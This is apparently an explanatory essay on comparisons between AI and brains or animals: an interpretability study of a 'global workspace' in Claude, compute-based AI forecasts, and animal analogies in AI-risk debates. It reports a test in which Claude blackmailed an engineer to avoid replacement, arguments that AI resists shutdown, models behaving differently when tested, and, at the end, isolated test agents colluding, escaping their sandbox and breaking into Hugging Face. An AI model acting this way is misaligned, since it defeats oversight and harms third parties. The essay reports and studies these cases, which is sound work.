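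The first argument is a good warning against judging a system by its fluency. The critics' conclusion doesn't follow from the second. Varley's patients had learned arithmetic with the help of language before they lost their language, so their case shows that an adult can calculate without it, but not that language had no part in building the skill. People also use more than their language networks to write the text that models train on. That text contains sums, plans, proofs and arguments, and a model that has to predict them will do better if it can work some of them out. Developers now also train models directly on problems with checkable answers.

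Evolution and childhood development shaped the brain's division of labour. Long connections between cells also take up space and energy, which favours keeping cells that work together close to each other. A language model starts with random parameters and no such division, and training could produce the same division, a different one or none. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out which.

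### A workspace in a language model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found one kind of division in Anthropic's Claude models. Their study, published in July, was inspired by a theory of the human brain that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In this theory, many specialized processes run side by side in the brain without our being aware of them. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "global workspace", where all these processes can use it. We can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it.

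In people, the usual sign that information is conscious is that they can report it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for internal patterns that made Claude ready to produce a particular word, even if it never did. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity would affect the activity in the final layer, where the model chooses its words:

J = average of (change in final-layer activity at this token or a later one) ÷ (small change in this layer's activity now)

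J is a table of numbers because a layer's activity has many components and each can affect all the others. The researchers averaged it over a thousand texts. A pattern that leads to "spider" in only one sentence mostly drops out of the average, while one that generally prepares the model to say "spider" remains. They called the collection of such patterns the J-space.

The researchers had searched only for patterns that the model could report, but found that it also used them in reasoning it didn't write out. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying out a sentence about a painting, the patterns for "nine" and then "seven" appeared in its middle and later layers, though neither word was in its output. When it had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" appeared. The researchers replaced this with the pattern for "ant", and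 the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this succeeded in 70% of 50 two-step questions.

The J-space makes up only a small part of the model's activity. In one test, the researchers split the pattern for a concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6 or 7% of it, and the rest. Swapping the small part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

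Claude could do a lot without using these patterns. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as that language's word for hello. Yet it still continued the passage in good Spanish when asked, and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

Next they removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each point in the text, across a range of layers. Claude remained fluent and could still judge whether a review was positive, find an answer in a passage and do well on multiple-choice exams. In the most severe version, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it had less to keep track of internally.

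The experimenters could damage Claude's reasoning and leave its fluency largely intact, the reverse of what had happened to Varley's patients. This suggests that fluency and reasoning are at least partly separable in the model too. But the patients reasoned without their language areas, whereas Claude's silent reasoning seems to use patterns tied to words. The method may exaggerate this link to words, since it can only detect concepts that have a one-token name and would miss reasoning that uses other patterns.

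Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space does many of the things a global workspace does, but they don't claim that Claude is built like a brain. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, discuss how the two differ in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Anthropic invited their comments, and its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits their model with inspiring much of the work. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark, but their own theory benefits from it, so their reservations are perhaps more informative than their praise.

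When a faint image becomes visible to a person, brain activity suddenly takes off and spreads about a quarter of a second after the image appears, rather than growing steadily. Dehaene and Naccache saw no proof in the first draft of the study that something similar happens in the model. Anthropic's researchers then gave the model blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from somewhat more than a third of the way through the model, the activity settled on one country or the other. This looks like the sudden switch in the brain, though it is less clear whether the two countries compete for entry to the global workspace as the theory requires.

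The human workspace also holds very little, three or four items by the usual estimates of working memory. About 25 J-space patterns are active in Claude at a time, but many of them are aspects of the same idea, and later analyses put the number of separate ideas at around six. Claude became only moderately worse at arithmetic when asked to hold something in mind while doing it.

Dehaene and Naccache say the key difference between a brain and Claude is that activity in a brain circulates. Loops between regions keep a thought going, and the brain stays active even when nothing is happening around it. In Claude, signals pass through the layers in one direction, once for each token, and stop when there is no more text to process. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because successive layers can carry out successive steps, and each word the model writes becomes part of its next input. Dehaene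 and Naccache also note that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events in its past.

Whether any of this involves experience depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Gurnee and colleagues take no position. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of something means that it has entered the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". On their theory a machine could be conscious, though the remaining differences are reasons for caution about this one. Philosophers who think experience is more than the availability of information will see evidence only of availability. The study can't settle this disagreement because it measured only what the information does.

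In one of the paper's experiments, researchers asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness. Claude normally writes about thoughts and feelings, but with part of the J-space removed, it described itself in a flat, mechanical way. Its writing also became flat and mechanical when they asked it to describe how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. The removed patterns evidently help Claude write about experience, including that of imaginary people. Claude can do this whether or not it has any experience of its own, so the flat self-description doesn't show that the researchers had switched off an inner life.

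## Ranking AI against insects, cats and humans

Gurnee and colleagues compared how information moves through a brain and through Claude. A cruder method compares only how much computing brains and machines do. It ranks machines against insects, mice, cats and people, on the assumption that a machine with an animal's computing power will have roughly that animal's abilities. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used this method in the 1980s and 1990s, and later forecasters used more elaborate versions to estimate when AI would transform the economy.

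### Moravec's retina and his paradox

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, began with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because computers could already do something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take:

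1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec scaled up from the retina to the brain, which is about 100,000 times as large, and estimated that matching a person's overall behaviour would take 100 trillion instructions per second. By the same method, he estimated that home computers of the late 1990s had about the power of an insect's nervous system. He expected robots to reach the level of a lizard around 2010, a mouse around 2020, a monkey around 2030 and a person around 2040.

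In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have enough power for a human brain in the 2020s. He was about right. A $1,600 video game graphics card released in 2022 can do about 80 trillion calculations per second. But a gaming computer doesn't behave like a person, or even like a lizard, because it also needs the right program, and we can learn very little about that program from the size of a brain.

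Moravec also described what people now call Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he pointed out that computers could do fairly well at draughts or intelligence tests, but nobody could give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless to us because evolution had been improving them for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning had evolved only recently. Sensing also involves far more data. In his essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he notes that our eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data per second, and calls it "preposterous" to think that the computers of the time were powerful enough to process it.

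The paradox is a problem for his ladder. If a machine can beat the world chess champion, as IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997, before any machine can run like a lizard, then machines are not acquiring abilities in the order that animals did. A machine can be better than people at one task and worse than an insect at another, and we can't predict from its total computing power which tasks those will be.

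### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a much more careful forecast from biology. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI (TAI), which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She measured computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication.

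Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated how much computing would be enough to do what a brain does. One of his methods counts the signals that cross synapses:

FLOP per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

A human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith allowed for 0.1 to 1 signal per second at each synapse and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives a total between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, but stressed that having such a computer is different from knowing how to program it.

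Cotra's main calculation then went like this:

1. A transformative model would need about ten times as much computing per second as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP, because existing network designs are probably less efficient.
2. Judging by the networks of 2020, a model that did this much computing would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly as many as the brain has synapses.
3. A larger model needs more training examples. Cotra assumed that the number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters.
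4. The cost of training is the FLOP per second, times the seconds in each example, times the number of examples.
5. Chips get cheaper, training methods improve and companies spend more, so one can estimate the year in which somebody could afford that cost.

She was most uncertain about what she called the horizon, which is how long a model has to act in each training example before anyone can tell whether it did well. A guess at the next word takes about a second to check, but a business plan might take years. Depending on the horizon, her middle estimate of the computation needed for training ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

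She also considered three other ways of using biology, which she called anchors, and gave each possibility a weight:

| Anchor | What training would require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Probably about 1,000 times the computing that one brain does by the age of 32 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Examples lasting years, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
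| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples lasting months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computing as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor allows | 10% |

The lifetime anchor assumes a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated that our average ancestor had about as much brain as a tiny worm. If 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time and each did 10⁴ FLOP per second, they did 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds. The two anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so biology alone left a very wide range of possible answers, and much depended on the weight Cotra gave each anchor. She said that these weights rested partly on intuition. When she shared the work in *Draft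 report on AI timelines*, she warned that her estimates were "very much in flux".

Cotra estimated a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of her report. She also noted that her method ranked the models of 2020 well below mice and only somewhat above bees, and she saw no obvious conflict between that ranking and what the models could do.

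In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI earlier, to about 2040, and put the chance of it arriving by 2030 at 15%. Her reasons, none of which came from new facts about brains, were that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, had come to think that short training examples might be enough, and had seen AI improve faster than she expected.

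### Testing the ladder on honeybees

One argument for the anchors was that computer vision models used about as much computing as a bee's brain and were about as good at visual tasks. Open Philanthropy had an intern, Eleni Shor, check this. Shor's post *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, published under the username guicost, compared how well bees and a vision model sorted pictures into categories after seeing very few examples.

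The results for bees came from a 2004 experiment by Shaowu Zhang and colleagues. A bee saw a sample picture as it entered a maze and then had to choose among four others, one of which led to sugar. The researchers trained the bees to find an identical picture, then tested them with pictures that only belonged to the same category as the sample, such as landscapes or star-shaped flowers. The bees were right about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A vision model from 2019 scored 73% on small, blurry photographs with five categories to choose from. Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five options.

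The model used about 20 million FLOP per picture. For the bee, Shor applied Carlsmith's figures for human neurons to a million neurons and a billion synapses, counted only the third of the brain that seems most involved in such learning, and guessed that each choice took five seconds. That came to 20 billion FLOP per choice, 1,000 times the model's figure.

Shor admits that this comparison favours the model. The model only sorts pictures, whereas the bee uses the same brain to fly, find its way home and look for flowers. The developers also trained the model specifically for this task, but nobody had trained the bees to sort by category. One reader thought a fairer comparison would imply a factor of about 20 rather than 1,000.

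Putting the factor of 1,000 into Cotra's forecast moved its middle date from about 2050 to 2035, though Shor recommended moving it only to 2045. Shor also thought the result gave the anchors some support, because a gap of 1,000 isn't much larger than the uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate. That is a fair comment on the estimates, but it means the test was easy to pass. If a model can use a thousandth of a bee's computing and still count as roughly matching it, then we can't tell much about which animal a machine will resemble from how much computing it does.

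### Yudkowsky's objection and the forecast's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary dialogues. He points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AI to match people as soon as a computer has 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that we take comparisons of computation seriously only because we know so little about how either turns it into thought.

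Most neurons can fire no more than about 200 times per second, so a brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can do a billion steps per second, one after another. Yudkowsky also argues that the computing an AI needs depends on how much its builders know, which nobody can plot on a graph. His main example is Moravec's 1988 forecast that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010 and that human-level AI would come with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but there was still no human-level AI.

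Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful even if AI doesn't work like a brain. If training an enormous network by existing methods would eventually produce transformative AI, and someone could afford this by 2052, then somebody will probably have built it by then, either that way or more cheaply. On this reading, the forecast gives a rough latest date, and better methods would only make transformative AI arrive sooner.

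The reply answers the point about watts, since a latest date can hold even if brains and machines use computation differently, as long as the compute-heavy method works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, suspecting that networks like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, however large they got. He seems to have been wrong. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review published in early 2026 on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that larger training runs have mostly kept producing better models, as Cotra expected.

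Her date has held up less well. The review uses effective computing, which is the amount of computing in a training run multiplied by the gains from better methods. Cotra, and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected this to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it has grown by a factor of about 10.7. Over five years, the expected growth would be 600-fold and the actual rate would give 140,000-fold. The largest error was in the gains from better methods, which Cotra estimated at about 30% a year and which were later measured at about 200%. She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, and said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. With the measured figures, Davidson's version of the model gives a date of about 2030.

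The brain estimate contributed little to this error, and it will have contributed little to the forecast's accuracy if 2030 turns out to be right. When effective computing grows more than tenfold a year, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only about a year. According to the same review, removing every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the forecast.

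Forecasters can now use measurements of AI models themselves. The research organization METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. For the best models, this length had risen from seconds and minutes to many hours by early 2026. It differs from Cotra's horizon, which is the length of a training example, because a model may learn skills from short examples and combine them in a long task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's results to predict when AI will be so good at programming that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it. The group moved its dates slightly earlier in its update for the second quarter of 2026.

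Alexander's blog describes the current range of forecasts for human-level AI as the late 2020s to the 2040s, and attributes later dates mainly to people who expect present methods to fail. Surveys have shown a wider spread. In late 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave on average a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked in the same survey about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2116. The two questions are similar, so the 69-year gap between the answers is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

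### How many fruit flies is GPT-3?

A quicker way to put a model on the ladder is to treat each parameter as one synapse. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the map of the fruit fly's brain contains roughly 50 million synapses:

175,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 3,500 flies

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 1,350 times the 130 million synapses that software detected in the fly's whole brain. A honeybee has around a billion synapses, so GPT-3 has about 175 parameters for each one. A person has between 570 and 5,700 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters.

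This comparison both overestimates and underestimates GPT-3. If ability matched size, a system equivalent to 3,500 flies should be able to do what one fly does, but GPT-3 couldn't have held a course in a gust of wind or landed on a ceiling, even if connected to a fly's body. A system equivalent to less than a five-hundredth of a person's synapses also shouldn't be able to write good English, but GPT-3 did, and it drew on more facts than most people know.

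Parameter count doesn't even rank language models correctly. In 2024 Meta released a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, equivalent to 160 flies by this measure. It scored about 67% on a broad set of exam questions on which GPT-3, a larger model, had scored 44%. Meta had trained its model on about 50 times as much text.

A synapse may also be worth more or less than one parameter. Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of several layers to imitate a single neuron from a rat, which suggests that it may be worth more. On the other hand, two neurons in a fly often share several synapses, and Shiu's simulation treated each such group as one connection with one strength, so a synapse might be worth less. The answer changes in proportion:

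| Parameters per synapse | GPT-3 in fruit flies | GPT-3 in honeybees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35,000 | 1,750 |
| 1 | 3,500 | 175 |
| 100 | 35 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 0.175 |
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.0175 |

No choice of row corrects both errors. If a synapse counts as 10,000 parameters, GPT-3 is smaller than a fly's brain, which might explain why it can't do what a fly does but makes its essays even harder to explain. Counting a synapse as a tenth of a parameter brings GPT-3 closer in size to a human brain, but then its inability to do what a fly does is stranger.

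If we rank by computation instead of connections, the ranking depends on how fast someone runs the model. GPT-3 does about 350 billion FLOP per token, or two per parameter. Shor estimates that a bee's whole brain does about 13 billion FLOP per second. GPT-3 therefore does as much computation as 27 bees at one token per second and 2,700 bees at 100 tokens per second, although it gives the same answers at either speed.

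### Cats, squirrels and ghosts

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, used a similar count in 2024 to argue that size doesn't determine intelligence. A house cat has about 800 million neurons, he said, with around 2,000 synapses each. That makes 1.6 trillion synapses, about as many as the largest language models had parameters. Yet he thought those models were less intelligent than a cat, which understands the physical world, has a lasting memory, can reason to some extent and can plan its actions. In his view, language models did none of this properly.

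LeCun's claim about reasoning is now the weakest of his claims. A cat can't prove a theorem, and by 2026 models had proved a few that no person had. Models can also finish software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, so it is hard to maintain that they can't plan at all. LeCun can answer that he means planning in the physical world, where an agent must predict what will happen if it jumps or pushes something. His point about memory is still partly right, since a model's parameters usually stay fixed after training.

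The physical world remains LeCun's best example of where AI falls short of a cat. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot using one of its models could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though not always at the first attempt. This is progress towards what LeCun says is missing, but a cat can leap onto a narrow shelf within minutes of entering a strange house. Anyone who ranks AI below or above a cat has to specify which ability they are comparing.

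In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, used a squirrel as his comparison. He said that if we understood a squirrel's mind, we would be most of the way to understanding a human one, and that language is a thin layer on top. He thinks that language models learn what a person would say but lack a goal in the world and the ability to keep learning from what happens when they act, as a squirrel does when it tries things and finds out what works.

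Hanson and Moravec (1998) discussed a similar idea when Moravec answered critics of his hardware forecasts. He said the founders of AI were wrong to think they could get full intelligence from "the conscious surface of human thought", because most of our intelligence is unconscious. Evolutionary history gives this some support. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, and our ancestors separated from those of squirrels only about 90 million years ago, so the two lines share about 85% of that history. But the time an ability took to evolve is a poor measure of how hard it is to build, because evolution was not directed toward producing skills such as mathematics.

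Sutton's view suggests that advanced reasoning depends on something like a squirrel's abilities. The mathematical results of 2026 count against that, because the models that produced them can't do most of what a squirrel does. He could reply that the models got the missing foundation from the human writing they were trained on. That may be true, and it would explain why their skills are so uneven, but it would also mean that developers can make a lot of progress without first building a system with a squirrel's abilities.

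Sutton's criticism of how models learn is less accurate than it was. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which he helped to invent, to train models on problems with checkable answers. But this training usually stops when they release the model, so it may repeat a mistake that thousands of users have already corrected. A squirrel, by contrast, can remember a week later that it found a store of nuts empty.

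Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied to Sutton in October 2025 that developers are building "ghosts", not animals. A zebra can run soon after it is born, so it evidently doesn't learn to run from scratch by trial and error. Most of the ability comes from evolution. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train a network to imitate what people have written, which Karpathy regards as a crude substitute. The result is a kind of distilled imitation of people, with no body or evolved drives. Karpathy agrees with Sutton that it can't keep learning as an animal does, but thinks developers could gradually make it more like one.

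Karpathy's comparison of AI to ghosts has an advantage over the ladder because it starts from how developers make the system. It suggests that a model will be strong at things people have written about at length and weak at things they do without putting into words, such as catching a ball. That describes GPT-3 much better than a comparison to 3,500 flies does. It fits newer models less well, because training on problems with checkable answers can teach them methods that nobody wrote down. We also can't run experiments on ghosts as we can on animals, so to find out whether a model can do something new, we have to examine the model itself.

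## Tigers, gorillas, ants and swarms in arguments about AI risk

Sutton's squirrel and Karpathy's ghosts are comparisons about what AI systems can do. In arguments about risk, people use other animals to predict what AI will do to us. Hesse's test applies here too. Comparing AI to a tiger supports a conclusion about AI only if AI and tigers are dangerous for similar reasons.

### The tiger cub

In an April 2025 interview, Geoffrey Hinton said that the best way to understand AI "emotionally" is to imagine owning a really cute tiger cub. The owner should worry, he said, unless they can be very sure the cub won't want to kill them when it grows up, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports that he also put the chance of AI taking over at 10 to 20%, but called this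 a "wild guess". The analogy may help people feel the worry, but it doesn't make his estimate more reliable.

A tiger cub is fairly harmless because it is small, but it already has a hunter's instincts, and being raised by people doesn't remove them. In 2003 a seven-year-old tiger that had performed for years with the Las Vegas entertainer Roy Horn seized him by the neck on stage and almost killed him. People still disagree about what set it off, but its training hadn't made it safe.

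Unlike a tiger, a language model has no inherited instincts that could emerge as it gets bigger, because its parameters start out random. But in 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it reach the goal. A more capable system would be better at noticing this and acting on it. If he is right, AI could come to resist its makers even without inherited instincts.

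Hinton says this has already begun, citing attempts by language models to blackmail engineers to prevent a shutdown (Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025). The best-known example is from a test that Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers gave Claude emails from an invented company, which showed that an engineer was having an affair and was about to replace Claude. Claude often threatened to expose him. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the test shows that a model can resort to blackmail under pressure, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

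The tiger analogy is most misleading about what the owner can do. Developers decide what to reward in training, and they can study a model's behaviour and train it again, whereas nobody can change how tigers evolved.

### Gorillas and ants

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes what he calls the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of gorillas and humans separated roughly ten million years ago. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide to do. Russell asks whether we could stay in control of our own future if we built machines much more intelligent than us.

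The gorilla comparison doesn't depend on the stronger side being hostile. The number of mountain gorillas rose from about 620 in 1989 to more than 1,000 by 2018 because people had decided to protect them. The gorillas had no more control over their recovery than over their decline. So even if advanced AI treated us well, we could still have lost control.

Gorillas declined partly because people are more capable, and developers are deliberately trying to make AI more capable than people. But people also wanted the gorillas' land and timber, and hunted them for meat. The comparison doesn't explain why AI would pursue goals that conflict with ours. Russell argues separately that we are bad at specifying what we want and that a machine pursuing a badly specified goal could do great harm. Gorillas also couldn't design humans, test early versions of them or switch them off, as we can with AI, at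 least for now.

People also needed more than greater intelligence to dominate gorillas. One unarmed person is no match for a gorilla, but people took over the forests because they cooperate in large numbers and pass on what they learn. An AI system could be better than us at mathematics and still lack this advantage, while many less impressive systems could have it if they worked together.

Stephen Hawking used ants to explain how AI could harm us without hating us. In a 2015 Reddit Q&A, he asked readers to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric project that would flood an anthill. They wouldn't hate ants, but it would be "too bad for the ants".

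Harm of this kind happens when a capable system pursues a goal, someone else's interests are in the way, and the system gives those interests little or no weight. Training can produce all three conditions. When developers reward an agent for solving a problem, they often score it only on whether it succeeded, not on how it affected anyone else. Developers also train models to consider other people's interests, so the risk depends on which training has more influence on the model's behavior when the two conflict. If Hawking is right, we should expect harm as a by-product, mostly where someone else has something that would help with the task.

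The comparison is less convincing about what the AI would know. An engineer can flood a valley without knowing there are ants in it. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want and what hurts them, so if it disregards our interests, it probably won't be out of ignorance.

### Mothers and dogs

Fortune (2025) remarked on Hinton's "apparent proclivity toward metaphors", and by August 2025 he had a more hopeful comparison. He said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, though he doesn't know how to do this.

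Hormones are part of what makes mammals care for their young. A female rat that has never had pups tends to avoid them at first. In 1968 Joseph Terkel and Jay Rosenblatt injected such rats with blood plasma from new mothers, and they began to care for pups sooner than other rats did. Evolution produced this response because animals that looked after their young left more descendants. A language model has no hormones or young. Training can reward caring behaviour, but nobody knows whether this would produce a concern for people that lasted in situations unlike those in training.

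According to Zhao (2025), Hinton argues that an AI with maternal instincts would keep them even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers wouldn't choose to stop caring about their children. He also thinks the care should be unconditional and that only other AI systems could restrain a "rogue AI mother". His point about rewriting code is a good one, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with mothers. A system would judge a change to its goals by the goals it already had, so a system that cared about us would have a reason to refuse a change that made it stop, but a system with a harmful goal would have the same reason to keep that goal. Developers would therefore need to get the goals right before the system could resist correction.

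Real mothers' care is also less unconditional than Hinton suggests. In her 1999 book *Mother Nature*, the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy collected evidence that mothers in many societies have abandoned infants when food or help was scarce. And a baby has only limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at night, but she decides where they live. So even if Hinton's plan worked and AI looked after us, we might not be in charge.

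Dogs are the most encouraging comparison, and their friendliness has a cause that researchers have studied by experiment. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began to breed silver foxes for tameness. He and Lyudmila Trut tested each generation's reaction to people and usually bred from only the tamest 5% or so of males and 20% of females. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were eager for human company and whimpered for attention like dogs. By the twentieth, 35% were. (The foxes came from fur farms, where earlier breeding had probably already made them somewhat tamer than wild ones.)

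Training a chatbot on people's ratings is a bit like this. Developers don't breed models, but they repeatedly strengthen behaviour that people like. Of the five comparisons, the dog therefore comes closest to describing a cause that is really present in training, and it implies that a model will be friendly in most of its dealings with people.

It is less clear that the friendliness will extend to situations nobody tested. Belyaev's group also bred a line of foxes for aggression by the same method, so selection produces whatever the breeder selects for. Developers select for success at tasks as well as for friendliness. A breeder who kept only the dogs that got the most food, without checking how they got it, would end up with many dogs that steal. Unlike foxes, models can also sometimes recognize a test, and could behave differently during it.

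### Barnett's objection and the replies to it

In *Against most AI risk analogies* (January 2024), Matthew Barnett objects to most of the comparisons people use in arguments about AI risk. His examples include a superior alien species, the sorcerer's apprentice, nuclear weapons and an engineered virus. He thinks we learn almost nothing from them about how real AI systems work, but they give people the impression that somebody has a detailed model of those systems.

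Barnett's main complaint is that people choose an analogy for the feeling it produces. On a podcast, Ajeya Cotra had compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been "equally valid". He accepts that the chimpanzee can show that an AI could turn out differently from what its makers intended, but he says it can't show that this is likely, because a retriever would suggest the opposite. He also notes that people worried about AI reject a comparison with Google Maps because nobody writes out a language model's behaviour line by line, but don't examine their own comparisons as strictly.

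Barnett is right that comparing AI to a frightening animal is not evidence. But we don't have to treat the chimpanzee and the retriever as equally good analogies, because humans have bred dogs for many generations to live with us and have not done this with chimpanzees. The ratings make AI training more like the dog's history, while the rewards for completing tasks raise problems that neither animal helps us understand.

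The usual reply to Barnett is that these comparisons only illustrate arguments that don't depend on them. *Analogy bank for AI safety* defends analogies in roughly this limited role. It treats cigarettes, for example, as a useful counterexample when someone doubts that any technology could do more harm than good. It agrees with Barnett that analogies mislead when people treat them as "load-bearing warrants", on which the conclusion rests.

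People can argue that AI is risky without comparing it to animals. Developers reward results they can measure, which differ somewhat from the results they want. A capable system may find unintended ways to get the reward. Some of these may involve getting access to things it shouldn't have or preventing people from interfering. Researchers can test each of these claims on real systems, unlike the claim that AI is a tiger.

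Barnett offered his own picture of AI, which he called deliberately evocative and not an argument. In it, AI systems grow up in our society, share many of our concepts and do jobs that we have shaped for them. He called this a "straightforward extrapolation" of the trends of 2024. A commenter on his post replied that we have no direct evidence about AI systems that don't exist yet, so we can't avoid arguing from what we know, and that Barnett's extrapolation was also reasoning by analogy, "with extra steps". That seems fair, since the extrapolation assumes that future systems will resemble present ones in the ways that matter. The reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because researchers have since been able to study agents that did serious damage.

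### The parrot as reassurance

Most of these animals make AI seem more dangerous, but a parrot can make it seem less so. Kempt and Lavie worry that people who know little about language models will hear them compared to parrots, underestimate what they can do, and so be more vulnerable to the risks. They add that the comparison might weaken public demand for regulation.

They argue for this effect but don't measure it, and the phrase could have the opposite effect. Someone who thinks a chatbot is only a parrot may doubt that it can find flaws in a bank's software, but may also want to keep it out of hospitals and courts. The phrase probably reassures people more about what AI could do on its own than about whether they can trust its answers.

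The 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" was mostly a list of warnings about costs, biased text and misplaced trust. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote it, also warned about agents in a February 2025 paper with three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which can write and run their own code without limits set by people. The risks, they said, grow as people hand over more control. One of their examples was a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the report against other warning systems and found that it was wrong.

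Mitchell can call a language model a stochastic parrot and still think that agents are dangerous, because a system can do harm without understanding anything. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and slowed or stopped thousands of computers. The program did not understand computers or damage in any of the four senses, but it did harm because it had access to other machines and its instructions made it keep copying itself.

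An agent differs from Morris's program because nobody writes out each of its steps. To do harm that nobody planned, it has to apply concepts to new cases, for example by working out what a stolen password might unlock. But it doesn't need to link the word "password" to anything outside computers, want a reader to believe something, or have any experience. So AI could be dangerous even if a sceptic is right that it lacks all of these. The parrot analogy is reassuring about agents only if it means that they can't do much, and evidence from mathematics and software already counts against that. Kempt and Lavie also point out that an AI's plan could get out of control without any ill intent, because the system pursued its task regardless of the consequences.

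### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of them contacted one another, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and her colleagues had written their warning.

OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to study the agents' messages and written reasoning. One was Cotra, who by then worked at METR. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research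 model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

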